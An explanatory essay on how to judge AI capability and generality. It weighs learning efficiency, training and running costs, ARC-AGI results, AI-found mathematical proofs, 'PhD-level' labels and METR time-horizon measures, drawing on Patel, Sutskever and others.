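A hundredfold difference in practice doesn't imply a hundredfold difference in ability. Suppose one student needs 10,000 hours to reach the skill another reaches in 100, and that each student gains a fixed amount of skill with every tenfold increase in hours. Starting from one hour, the first student needs four tenfold increases and the second needs two, so the second gains twice as much from each. After 100 hours on a new subject, the first student would be half as skilled as the second, which is a serious disadvantage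 but far smaller than a factor of 100. Likewise, the ratios of 151,000 or a million between a model's words and a child's don't imply equally large differences in ability.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever replied that such people have the "it" factor, and that he had known one when he was an undergraduate. Patel then suggested that pretraining might amount to 10,000 hours of practice that the developer gets for free. Sutskever agreed that pretraining plays some of the role of childhood and evolution. But he said that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data, knows far less than a model but knows it more deeply, and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make.

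The story is persuasive because it compares two people. They have similar brains and schooling, so the difference in how much they practised probably reflects a difference in talent. Neither has time in a career to practise every new task for 10,000 hours. A developer can give a model that much practice on many tasks, so a model that learns inefficiently can still be worth the money.

### Equal scores at very different costs

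The cost of training a model to a given level falls every year, about threefold from better algorithms alone, so any estimate of a model's level from its cost has to account for when it was trained. Part of that fall comes from better training data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study he funded with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The main advances were in filtering text and generating synthetic text. A model can therefore become cheaper to train because its data improved, with little change in how well it learns from that data.

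Results on ARC-AGI-2 show that cost can be a poor guide to score. A model with 76 million parameters, about a five-thousandth the size of the largest K2 model, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after its developers trained it from scratch. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a system with no neural network that searches for short programs to explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a computing cost of $0.000035 each. They put this on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, though the best of those was 24% and the two sets of puzzles differ. They had also given the system pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as objects, which Chollet's formula would count as priors but the computing cost doesn't include.

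The cost of running a model is no better a guide to its capability than the cost of training it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per task, because ARC Prize considers efficiency in solving problems part of intelligence. Users can set how much GPT-6 Astra reasons before each move. With the standard software, it did better and cost less the more it reasoned, because it finished the games in fewer moves.

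| Reasoning effort | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 |

Spending still matters when everything else is equal, since a developer who trains the same design on more data usually gets a better model. It is a poor guide to capability when the designs, the data or the years differ, as they nearly always do. Even with everything else equal, Sutskever expects 100 times more scale to make a difference but not to transform everything.

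### Whether a new proof shows generality

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. Earlier that autumn, an OpenAI model had solved another Millennium Prize problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

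No training text contained these proofs, so a lookup table like Chollet's could not have produced them. They show that a learner that needs too much data can still do more than repeat it, so how efficiently a system learns evidently doesn't determine what it can do with its knowledge.

Sutskever's complaint was that skill at one kind of task doesn't carry over to others, and the proofs don't test that. Claude had proved theorems before, even though this one was new to everyone. Similarly, Sutskever's first student might well win a competition with entirely new problems and still struggle in an ordinary job. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to training because a computer can check attempts without a human expert.

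According to Faisal, the ARC Prize organisers say that these proofs and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 draw on the same abilities to acquire goals, plan, remember and explore. This is a reasonable guess, and models became much better at both in the same year. But developers may have trained for the two separately, in which case success at one would not be a sign of success at the other.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He accepts that AI has had more success at things like finding counterexamples than at building theories. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong count of the most-discussed open problems, doesn't support the claim about counterexamples, which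 made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The count covers only problems that people had already posed, so it can't be used to test Ord's claim.

Amodei argued to Patel in February that models already generalise well from tasks a computer can check to other tasks. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi mostly agrees, but adds that models do somewhat less well outside what they trained on. The proofs are good evidence that models generalise within mathematics. Evidence of the generality Sutskever found missing has to come from work that has little in common with a model's training.

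### Good and bad results from one model

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, has been through several such tests. On ARC-AGI-3 it scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without.

It did much worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and the paper estimates that people would do so 77% of the time. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and reported that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually give between 40% and 60%, so the below-chance score may be bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the gap between 60% and 77%, and these results give no sign that newer models are closing it.

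In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. One can take this as evidence for generality, because a system known mainly for its work with text and code can also operate a simulated body, which no chess program could do, or as evidence against it, because the system failed more than a third of the time.

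### What changed in Patel's view and what did not

In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson expected a gold medal to be one more benchmark. By their second interview (Patel, *Grant Sanderson*, June 2026), models had won gold, and Patel said Sanderson had been right. He then asked whether there could still be lots of jobs that AI can't do once it has solved a Millennium Prize problem. In November he answered his own question, saying that GPT-6 can solve such problems but can't be his video editor.

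Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the November essay, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel was persuaded by the success in mathematics and by data from inside the companies. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. Patel thinks AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and settling many conjectures gives them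 only part of that understanding. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method works, which they can often measure.

Patel still thinks current models are narrow, worse than people at almost everything, and slower to master a new video game. But he no longer concludes from these weaknesses that broadly capable AI is far off. He now expects a model that is good at AI research, and not much else, to help build successors that are good at everything.

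The last step is the least certain. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into scores that a computer can calculate and a model can't raise without meeting the goal. Patel replies that researchers already have usable measures, such as error in predicting text, and that advances found on one problem tend to help with others. He also cites his study with Han, because AI researchers can filter text and write synthetic text without specialists in other fields. But that study covers only pretraining, and it doesn't show that an automated AI researcher could replace the experts developers pay to help with later training.

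Patel's remark about video games also needs qualifying. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than most people in ARC-AGI-3, and leading models nearly matched the best students in the text games of *Learn2Play Bench*. Patel is probably still right about long commercial games. In his *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Erdil expects full automation of human work only around 2040, so he doesn't treat quick mastery of games as a sign that it is close.

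### "High school" and "PhD-level"

People often describe a model's level by a stage of education. Amodei told Patel that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and were beginning to do PhD and professional work. He said the frontier was a little uneven, with programming further ahead.

These labels follow the order in which schools teach. Children learn to add before they learn algebra, and a university can assume that its students have learned both. Models don't gain abilities in that order. In Patel's summary of recent years, a 2023 model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and a 2024 model could solve hardly any problems in a high school mathematics competition. The 2023 model could already write a passable essay on a university subject, so no single school year matched its abilities.

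The labels also suggest abilities that nobody has tested. Someone with a doctorate in chemistry has usually spent years on one problem, noticed when an experiment went wrong, changed plans and explained the result to sceptical colleagues. A chemistry exam measures little of this, but it predicts these abilities fairly well in people because their scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Chollet makes the same point about chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong human player must have learned it using a general ability that can also be used for other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Models that answer doctoral-level questions scored near chance at choosing between research proposals, which is close to what a doctorate trains people to do.

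A degree also indicates roughly how much experience a person has learned from. Everyone who earns a doctorate has had roughly the same few decades of life and, at Patel's rate, a few hundred million words. When people have had similar amounts of experience, the level they reach is some guide to how efficiently they learn. It stops being a guide when one learner has had thousands of times as much text as another. Calling a model "PhD-level" encourages readers to assume that it learned as a person does and to expect a person's flexibility. Saying that it "answers doctoral-level chemistry questions" doesn't create that expectation.

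### Measuring ability directly

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure doesn't use school grades or training costs. In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk from around 2025 at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, the speaker says the horizon was doubling about every seven months and would reach a full day's work in early 2027. The best models of late 2026 often complete software tasks of that length, somewhat ahead of the forecast.

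To find the horizon, researchers fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. If h is the horizon and t the time a person needs, the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents, 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight, give a rough idea of how this works. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, β is about 0.66 and the horizon is 2.2 hours. The same curve puts the length at which the agents would succeed 80% of the time at only 16 minutes. Two data points are very few for such a fit, and the 80% figure lies well outside them, but the calculation shows how much a headline number depends on the success rate someone chooses.

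Human working time is also an imperfect unit. Reading a million words takes a person weeks and a model minutes, yet the model may fail at a short task that depends on taste. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't be placed on the scale, because nobody has found one in 167 years. A horizon measured on software tasks doesn't show how well a model can edit videos or fold laundry, so a claim about generality needs separate horizons for many kinds of work.

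Tests like ARC-AGI-3 measure something closer to Chollet's definition, because they count how many actions a player needs to learn a new game. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of known ones. Patel suggests going further by training an AI only on text written before 1700 and seeing how quickly it works out general relativity. Far less text survives from before 1700 than developers use today, so the AI would have to learn from little data as well as go beyond it.
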